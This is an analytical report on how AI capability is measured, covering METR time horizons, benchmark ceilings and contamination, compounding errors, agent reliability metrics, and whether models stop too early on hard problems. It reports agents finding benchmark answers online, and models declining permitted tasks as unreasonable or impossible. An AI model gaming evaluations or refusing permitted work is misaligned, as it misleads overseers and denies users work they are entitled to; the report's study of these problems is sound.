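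Equal increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal increases in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly each time the human completion time doubles. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises fairly evenly outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 4 minutes and o1 of 40, so most of that improvement fell in the range where difficulty hardly changes. The later growth from one hour to several falls outside that range, so this finding is no reason to discount it.

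### Harder tests and what they cost

The obvious fix is to write harder tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The tasks Kinniment and colleagues used in November are longer and more open-ended. They include scoring philosophical arguments, at which models did worse than people.

Long tasks are expensive because people have to be paid to do them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically uses about four attempts per task, which brings the cost to $32,000, and an attempt that fails doesn't provide a completion time. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. Open-ended tasks have the same costs, plus the cost of judging the results. Matt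 Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Exam questions are cheaper, but they soon become too easy for new models. MMLU's best-known successor, named Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, consists of very difficult questions written by experts from more than 100 fields. The exam's own paper reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, put the best score at about 25% by October 2025, and Lee found a leading score of 44.7% in April 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools.

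The score rose from 8% to 74.2% in 22 months, which is about 3.5 units on the logistic scale, or roughly one unit every six months. At that pace, it would gain another unit around the middle of 2027 and reach about 89%, where small differences become hard to interpret. It could take longer, since the use of tools probably accounts for part of the rise, or the score could stall earlier if enough of the answers in the benchmark's answer key are wrong.

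The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. That score can't be compared directly with Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the older version, so each repair also makes progress harder to track over time.

### How a combined index gets around the ceiling

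The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to join the broken records together. It uses nearly the same logistic formula, but each benchmark has its own difficulty, D, and its own slope, α, and each model has a capability, C:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A benchmark with a steep slope gives clearly different scores to models of similar ability. If the slope is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using whatever scores exist. Suppose an old model took only MMLU, a new one took only Humanity's Last Exam, and a third took both. The third model's scores allow the other two to be compared, so the index can keep rising after MMLU has stopped being useful.

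The scale is arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because it changed the scale. The larger problem is that the index has only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have taken only a minority of the tests. Where there are few results, the scores depend heavily on the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape.

New benchmarks can also bias measurements of progress. Many of those from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis found that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. He argues that this could explain part of the acceleration in the ECI around the time reasoning models arrived. METR's time horizons might have the same problem, because their longer tasks also separate models more sharply than their shorter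 ones. If so, the two measures don't independently confirm each other.

I find this plausible as a partial explanation. Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive", and reasoning models did improve greatly on difficult tasks. WeirdML, the one index that showed no acceleration, fits his account because it is a single test whose make-up didn't change in this way. It fits equally well with Epoch's explanation that companies hadn't trained their models for the test's unusual conditions.

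### How scores can exaggerate progress

A model may also score well because its training data included the test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, which include contamination, wrong labels and ambiguous questions, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. They cite an OpenAI analysis of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software fixes, that found problems that pushed scores both down and up. Some automatic tests rejected correct solutions, and scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training.

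Private questions can help show whether a model scores well because it trained on the public ones. Only about 15% of METR's tasks are public, and for most models, leaving them out changes the 50% time horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but METR suspects that this mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Almost the whole difference came from a handful of tasks that involve optimising machine-learning code, and Opus 4.6 does well on this type of problem elsewhere. Anthropic also told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. The lower scores on Mercor's held-out extension of GDPval are harder to dismiss, because the ranking of the models changed too.

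Companies can raise a benchmark score even without leaked questions. Bengio and colleagues note that developers sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over well to real applications. Developers have years to do this when a test stays the same, which may be one reason older benchmarks are more often saturated.

The choice of tasks creates a more general bias. Naam argues that scoring by computer favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Witkin makes a similar complaint in *Against the METR graph*, citing METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones: the original tasks involve no other agents and rarely require care with limited resources or punish mistakes. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers, because software tasks with clear goals are a real and valuable kind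 of work. But uneven training makes the bias stronger. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, so models often improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test.

These errors don't cancel out neatly. Ceilings and wrong answer keys make progress look slower than it is, mainly for the best models. All-or-nothing scoring hides progress at first and exaggerates it later. A nearly exhausted task suite like METR's makes the newest estimates very uncertain and probably somewhat too high. Contamination raises scores, but it exaggerates the pace of progress only if it gets worse from one model to the next. Training on easily checked tasks probably makes AI in general look like it is improving faster than it is.

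A flat score is weak evidence of a slowdown if it is near the ceiling, or near zero under all-or-nothing scoring. It would be much stronger evidence if several generations of models stayed at 40% on a large test with a sound answer key. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam could have levelled off in this way, but they rose from about 25% to about 74% in 13 months.

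## Why can a system that finishes long tasks still be too unreliable to use?

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 means the model can be expected to fail on about half of the tasks that take an expert that long. Few employers would accept that failure rate from a contractor, particularly if nobody could tell in advance which tasks would fail. It is also hard to tell from the estimate how short a task has to be before the model almost never fails.

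### How small errors add up

Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, and the number of steps the model can complete at a success rate of s is:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
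| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a test of single steps, which would look like a plateau, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) infer in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make AI progress look slower than it is. The same arithmetic is discouraging for anyone who needs high reliability, because a model that completes 693-step tasks half the time can handle only 10-step tasks if it must succeed 99% of the time.

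The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the task and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

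All but the two smallest of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. But after 15 turns, fewer than half of the best model's runs were still error-free. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, the share would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which could have been because the text was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the more new errors the models made, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct record almost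 perfectly, but still did worse when the record contained mistakes. A plausible cause is that language models learn to produce likely continuations, and another error is the most likely continuation of a page of errors.

Reasoning largely removed the problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 added up 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added up 120. DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six when it had to answer without reasoning first.

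So a different kind of training fixed a weakness that making models bigger had not, at least on this task. An agent also has no good reason to do this task without code, since a short program can add 2,176 numbers without error.

### Newer tests of long tasks

More recent models still do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that simulates chains of physical events in a 3D world. On 13-step chains, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, so the decline depends heavily on the supporting software.

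Reliability seems to depend a lot on whether something reminds the model where it is in the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which follows up the running-sum experiment, found that models didn't lose count when they wrote the counter out. Models did lose count in an experiment by Pai and Xian with 196 dependent tool calls, where they had to track the round implicitly. *ASIWorld* (2026) found a similar difference among agents in a survival game. Most agents eventually recovered from errors that produced an explicit message, though often after a lot of trial and error. They were much worse at remembering details from the instructions when no message prompted them, and they tended to skip small closing steps that had no counter.

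It is less clear whether self-conditioning still affects the best models on realistic work. Some failures resemble it, such as those in Vending-Bench, where models run a simulated vending-machine business. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection with how full the model's context window was, so a lack of memory probably didn't cause them, though this doesn't show that earlier mistakes did.

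Length isn't always the main problem either. *CEO-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can increase a simulated company's cash over 500 days. When the test was shortened to 50 days, every model still finished with less cash than it started with. If compounding errors were the only cause, the models should have done much better on a task one-tenth as long.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), applied the idea of compounding to METR's time horizons. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% time horizon h as its half-life:

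P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 50% horizon also determines the horizon for every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

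Ord's model worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure, but the fit has become much worse since. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, while Ord's model predicts nearly four hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
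|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes | about 70 minutes |

The most likely explanation is that failures cluster in certain tasks instead of being spread evenly over time. If an agent had a half-life of 20.5 hours on three quarters of the tasks and only 41 minutes on the rest, it would succeed overall 50% of the time at 12 hours and 80% of the time at 70 minutes, which are the figures for Opus 4.6. The split and the half-lives are invented, but they show how a minority of hard tasks can reduce the 80% horizon by a much larger proportion than the 50% one. Without the hard quarter, the 80% horizon would be about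 6.6 hours and the 50% horizon 20.5 hours.

In METR's tests, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon, which is direct evidence that failures cluster on particular tasks. OpenAI's in-house estimates are 46% success on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on those of four to eight hours. Ord's rule would predict about 21% for the longer tasks, so these estimates also suggest that failures aren't spread evenly.

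Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Bigger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that his constant rate was probably wrong. With κ at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 drops from nearly four hours to about 1 hour 50 minutes, which removes most of the mismatch.

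Hamilton suggests that people may be better at correcting their errors. But Ord had pointed out in his original essay that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if no agent ever corrected an error. A mixture of more and less skilled people could also explain the human results. If the failure rate really falls during a task, an agent that has worked well for hours deserves more trust than one that has just started. But if the curve only reflects a mixture of tasks, the agent's good record mostly shows that it got one of the easier ones.

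Some of the mismatch comes from the measurement. Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks lengthen its 50% horizon but shorten its 80% horizon, which nearly doubled to over two hours when METR counted those tasks as successes. METR also tried a version in which all models share the same slope, which best predicted results on unseen families of tasks. In that version, Opus 4.6's horizons are roughly 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 35 minutes at 80%. Ord's ratio would give 2 hours 40 minutes at 80%, so the mismatch is less than a factor of two, instead of more than three.

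Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. This may also help explain why the 80% horizon moved only from 20 to 27 minutes between o3 and Opus 4.5. A small improvement could take a model quickly through that range, and progress would then slow near 30 minutes.

Estimates at 99% reliability are close to useless. Ord's constant rate would give Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve that far gives about 20 seconds. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but Ord notes that its 99% horizons can be 20 times shorter. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the horizons it does publish, which is reasonable but untested.

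### Measuring reliability directly

Time horizons combine a model's results on many tasks, so they don't show whether it would succeed again on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this and other aspects of reliability separately from accuracy. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

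| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
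| Robustness | Environment | How much survives when data formats or names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much survives when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent breaks no rules |
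| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers kept 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and asked agents how confident they were.

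Two agents with the same 60% accuracy can differ in how reliably they repeat a success. If one agent always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, then in five tries it solves 60% of tasks at least once and 60% every time. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every attempt, it solves 99% of tasks at least once but only 8% all five times. Researchers call the share of tasks solved at least once in k tries pass@k, and the share solved every time pass^k. Pass@k matters to a developer who can pick the best of five attempts, while pass^k matters to customers who ask an airline for the same refund on different days.

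The study measures outcome consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half succeed. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs scores only 0.36. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. An earlier draft of the study reported 30% to 75%, but its formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The team has since corrected the formula and blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies of the test online.

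Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than earlier models, but no more reliable on the GAIA benchmark. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run, but in a different order. They handled broken tools well, yet some did noticeably worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Calibration and safety improved more, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

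The results can also be read more optimistically. On the tracker, the four most accurate agents also have the four most consistent outcomes. The least accurate agent comes fifth, because consistent failure counts as consistency. Overall reliability, which averages every dimension except safety, also has less room to rise than accuracy. The lowest-ranked agent already scores 0.69 for reliability with 17% accuracy, and the highest-ranked scores 0.87 with 75%. From the lowest-ranked to the highest-ranked, the distance from a perfect score shrinks by 58% for reliability and 70% for accuracy, which is not a dramatic difference. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, so it can't show how much improving the software would help.

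Discrimination, or how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, is the more worrying result. If it were high, people could check only the results with low confidence. But the most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80%, scores 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, so its stated confidence gives almost no indication of which fifth of its results is wrong.

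Models differ widely in how often they guess at factual questions instead of saying they don't know. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In late October, the rates were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four are recent, capable models, so the technology doesn't make frequent guessing unavoidable. However, a low rate isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

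### What checking and retries can fix

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, treats unreliability as a limit. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph based on 50% success doesn't measure reliability at all. He also argues that much recent progress probably came more from added tools, such as code interpreters and verification, than from larger models.

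He is right that 50% is a low bar, but the 80% horizon has also grown quickly, from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 roughly a year later. If tools produced the improvement, that may count against language models on their own. It also means that engineering can remove some of the unreliability, and people who want working software have no reason to care which part of the system catches a bug.

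A good check can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete without an error. A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete 69 in a row about half the time. If a check catches every error and allows one retry, the chance of getting a step wrong falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the model can complete about 6,900 steps half the time. This assumes that a second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first, which won't hold for a step the model doesn't know how to do.

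Checking the finished work can also help. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, seven independent attempts include at least one success 99% of the time, and a perfect check would identify it. Without a check, the user doesn't know which of the seven answers is right. Taking the most common answer is an easy substitute, but Sinha and colleagues found that it only slightly increased the length of the running-sum task that models could complete.

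When an agent retries until its work passes a check, the check's errors limit how reliable the accepted results can be. If half of all attempts are correct and the check accepts every correct one but also 20% of the wrong ones, 17% of accepted results will be wrong, however many times the agent tries. If the check accepts only 1% of the wrong ones, that falls to about 1%. No check helps on tasks that the model always fails, such as the one-third of tasks near GPT-5's horizon that it never solved.

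Some design changes improve performance on long tasks without a better model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that stores the state of a task outside the model's context and updates it only with facts confirmed by the environment. The paper reports gains on two agent benchmarks. *PARC* (2025) describes a coding agent that assesses its own work, and attributes much of the agent's ability to finish long tasks to its structure. But the agent's self-assessment missed several errors. A model that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error, whereas the result of a software test doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

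Running a model inside more elaborate software can make its results worse. In *CEO-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse inside their makers' own coding agents than with a minimal program, and took far fewer actions per simulated day there.

AI systems are weakest at engineering when the evidence that a decision was right arrives late. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks models to choose between possible directions for a long project, and their accuracy falls as the consequences get further away. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models already reasoned longest about the hardest choices. The paper suggests that the information needed to choose correctly appears only in the later work, in which case more reasoning beforehand can't supply it.

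According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is also harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Training therefore does the least to make models reliable on work that is hard to check.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that fully autonomous, high-stakes work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last, but that doesn't necessarily make progress slow. Under Ord's constant-rate model, adding a nine to accuracy at a given task length, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires the time horizon to grow tenfold. That took about two years when the horizon doubled every seven months, and would take about one year at the recent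 doubling time of three to four months. But the model is probably too optimistic about short tasks, so the wait could be much longer.

Most users don't need an agent to be 99.9% reliable if someone reviews its work. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, an agent gets it right half the time, and a review takes one hour and always finds the errors. The person spends an hour on each review and has to do the task themselves in half the cases, so the average is three hours, which saves one. If the review takes two hours, the agent saves nothing. The agent saves time only if its success rate is higher than the review time divided by the time the person would need to do the task. A 50% success rate can therefore be good enough for a program with thorough automatic tests. An 80% success rate may be too low for a legal brief if checking every citation and argument takes nearly as long as writing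 it.

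## Do AI models fail at hard problems because they do not try?

An agent that gives up after ten minutes gets the same score as one that works for a week and fails. A success rate therefore doesn't show whether a model lacked the ability or stopped too early. The difference matters because a firmer instruction might fix early stopping, while a missing ability needs a better model or better tools. Two well-known AI results of 2026 came only after someone told the model, in effect, to keep trying.

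### Two results that took some persuasion

At first, Claude Mythos Preview would not engage with the problem that led to its faster attack on shortened AES. Anthropic reports that the early runs ended with messages calling AES "just genuinely hard" and saying there was nothing easy to find. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and that they need a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote the software that directed its agents to tell them to look for new ideas, and found some that would help against a version with 6 of the cipher's 10 rounds. The researcher asked why it wasn't attempting 7 rounds.

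Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three more prompts of any substance:

- A few hours later, Claude was still looking for simple attacks. The researcher wrote that the model was as good as a top researcher and that the goal was to find new attacks.
- The next morning, Claude wanted to switch to a different cipher. The researcher told it to keep the target and find something worth publishing.
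- That night, the researcher repeated that they weren't looking for low-hanging fruit and wanted genuinely hard findings.

None of these messages contained any cryptography. Three days later the model found the central idea of the attack, which it refined over the next few days. By then it had produced a billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Two researchers who were not experts in the field then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The result doesn't affect any deployed system, because the full cipher has three more rounds than the shortened version attacked, and the attack would be completely impractical even against that version.

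OpenAI's example comes from graph theory. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, a cycle is a loop of these lines, and a bridge is a line whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. According to the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that covers each line exactly twice.

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* contains the full instructions that led GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to a proof. They told the model to assume that a complete proof exists and that partial progress wouldn't count. The model could run up to 64 agents at once. The instructions told it to start them on very different approaches, keep most of them unaware of which approach was currently favoured, and have some of them try to find flaws in every candidate proof. They also told it not to search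 the web to find out whether the problem was still open, and to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up".

The proof reportedly took under an hour. If so, the eight-hour minimum can't have worked by keeping the agents busy that long. It may have stopped them from giving up in the first few minutes, or it may have made no difference. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in the necessary effort. According to the article, many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid looking for a new proof by pointing to people's failed attempts.

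### Do models underestimate themselves?

Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that models often act on outdated beliefs about what they can do, and that they became able to solve long-standing problems before they had learned that they could. Goedecke doesn't mean belief in the human sense, and all the examples describe behaviour. Older coding agents asked to review every file in a project would check a few, decide that the request was unreasonable and stop. Older models asked to count to one hundred would count to ten and skip to the end.

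Goedecke predicted in July 2025 that developers would fix this kind of refusal by the end of the year, and thinks they mostly did. The same could happen with research. Models should need less encouragement as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data and turn up in searches. Goedecke expects discoveries to speed up even if models' capabilities stop improving.

In the AES messages, Claude described the cipher as hard but did not describe itself as weak. It may have judged its own ability accurately but relied on the published literature to judge the problem's difficulty. Experts can make the same mistake. Sutherland points out that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, which sustains the reputation. The remedies differ a little. Examples of AI success would correct a model's view of its own ability, while an instruction to assume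 that a proof exists addresses its view of the problem.

An older dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether a model could not solve a problem or would not. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers argued that reasoning models couldn't reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, once it had more than eight disks. Goedecke replies that the models declined to go further. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that ten disks require 1,023 moves, then wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", although a language model can produce a list of a thousand moves.

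A model that wrote out the full list of moves could still get some wrong. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right and never repairs an error, it solves the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time. At 99% per move, it solves the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. So a model that stops at ten disks may be avoiding a task it would probably fail anyway.

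One of Goedecke's own experiments also suggests that a refusal can hide a real limit. After he used a technique for removing refusals on a small Qwen model, it attempted the eight-disk puzzle but failed about halfway through. Goedecke concedes that a model might have a sensible reason to stop, if it has some awareness of its maximum output length. The test is difficult to repeat on current models because they tend to write a program that prints the moves.

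Research systems that run without supervision also stop too early. *Agon* (2026), which describes one such system, lists "motivation failures" among its problems. When a first experiment gave a negative result, the system concluded that the idea was infeasible, where a human researcher would suspect a bug in the code. It could also start writing up its results too early, which looked like progress but ended the search. *Agon* attributes these failures to a lack of intrinsic drive. A simpler explanation, which it also mentions, is that the model lacks information about how often first experiments fail. That would be much easier to fix.

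But models also make the opposite mistake. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested them on reasoning problems of increasing difficulty and found that they kept attempting problems far beyond their ability, even when the instructions encouraged them to admit they didn't know. Without such instructions, only DeepSeek-V3.2 ever expressed doubt, in less than 1% of cases.

These findings are compatible if models judge difficulty by reputation. A model would then attempt a made-up puzzle, which has no history of failure, but not a famous conjecture or a thousand tedious moves, which resemble tasks people decline. This is only a guess, because nobody seems to have tested the same models on both kinds of task. If it is right, the claim that models underestimate themselves is too general, and making them more confident across the board would probably produce more futile attempts as well as more discoveries.

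### What changed besides the encouragement

In both successes, encouragement came with a great deal of computing. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of proving a conjecture. If 64 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, even if no agent becomes more confident. Real agents' attempts aren't fully independent, but OpenAI tried to make them more so with a prompt that hid the favourite approach from most of the agents.

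One agent can also correct another's pessimism without help from a person. The other main result that Anthropic published with the AES attack was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Two agents investigated the key idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. A human operator gave occasional guidance, mostly of the kind a project manager would give. This result also cost about $100,000.

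The prompts gave the models direction as well as encouragement. Telling Claude to keep its target was an instruction about scope. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to assume that a proof exists directed it to prove the conjecture rather than look for a counterexample. This is useful only if the conjecture is true, since otherwise the 64 agents would have been looking for a proof that doesn't exist.

Sometimes a model tries hard and still fails until someone changes its approach. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes agents that spent eight hours on one mathematical problem in a mode called "TryHarder" without closing the gap in their argument. Someone then made them ask what kind of problem it was, and within fifteen minutes they found an elementary proof. The proof built on partial results from the earlier work, but continuing with the same approach had evidently stopped helping.

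Giving a model different token budgets for the same problems separates effort from ability more cleanly. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested two small models this way, restarting them with budgets of between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens. On the problems that weren't immediately easy, Ministral-3's success rate rose from 0% to 19%, 45% and 79% as its budget grew, while Gemma-4's stayed between 10% and 12%. More computing would have fixed most of Ministral-3's failures, but Gemma-4 had reached a limit, at least within that range. Gemma-4 even failed some problems that it had solved with a smaller budget.

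*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes a version of this test that randomly assigns different budgets to runs of the same model on the same problem. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra work is worthwhile on average, even if many of the longer attempts still fail.

Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents trained language models with up to 1,000 GPU-hours each. Most used less than half of the credit they had for their own thinking. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, while Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used about 1,000 each, yet people preferred the model Gemini trained to theirs. Across all ten agents, GPU time had a correlation of −0.21 with human ratings and −0.01 with progress on benchmarks. More effort could still help any given agent, because these correlations compare different agents, and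 a better agent may need fewer experiments. GPT-6 Astra, whose model made the most progress on the benchmarks, spent nearly all of its thinking credit.

### How often do attempts succeed?

A few successes after encouragement prove little unless we know how many encouraged attempts failed. In a 2026 lecture quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce successes but not failures. In August, for example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the token cost of its solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), who took this as the cost of each problem, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

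According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that Claude Fable, an existing public model, reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours. He said it worked alone, with a generic prompt and no internet access. If so, anyone with access to Fable could already have solved those problems by asking it to, which strongly supports the idea of a capability overhang. But Alpöge already knew that an AI could solve these ten problems. Someone choosing from thousands of open problems would have had a much lower success rate.

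In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 722 manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Most results followed one fixed procedure and needed about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

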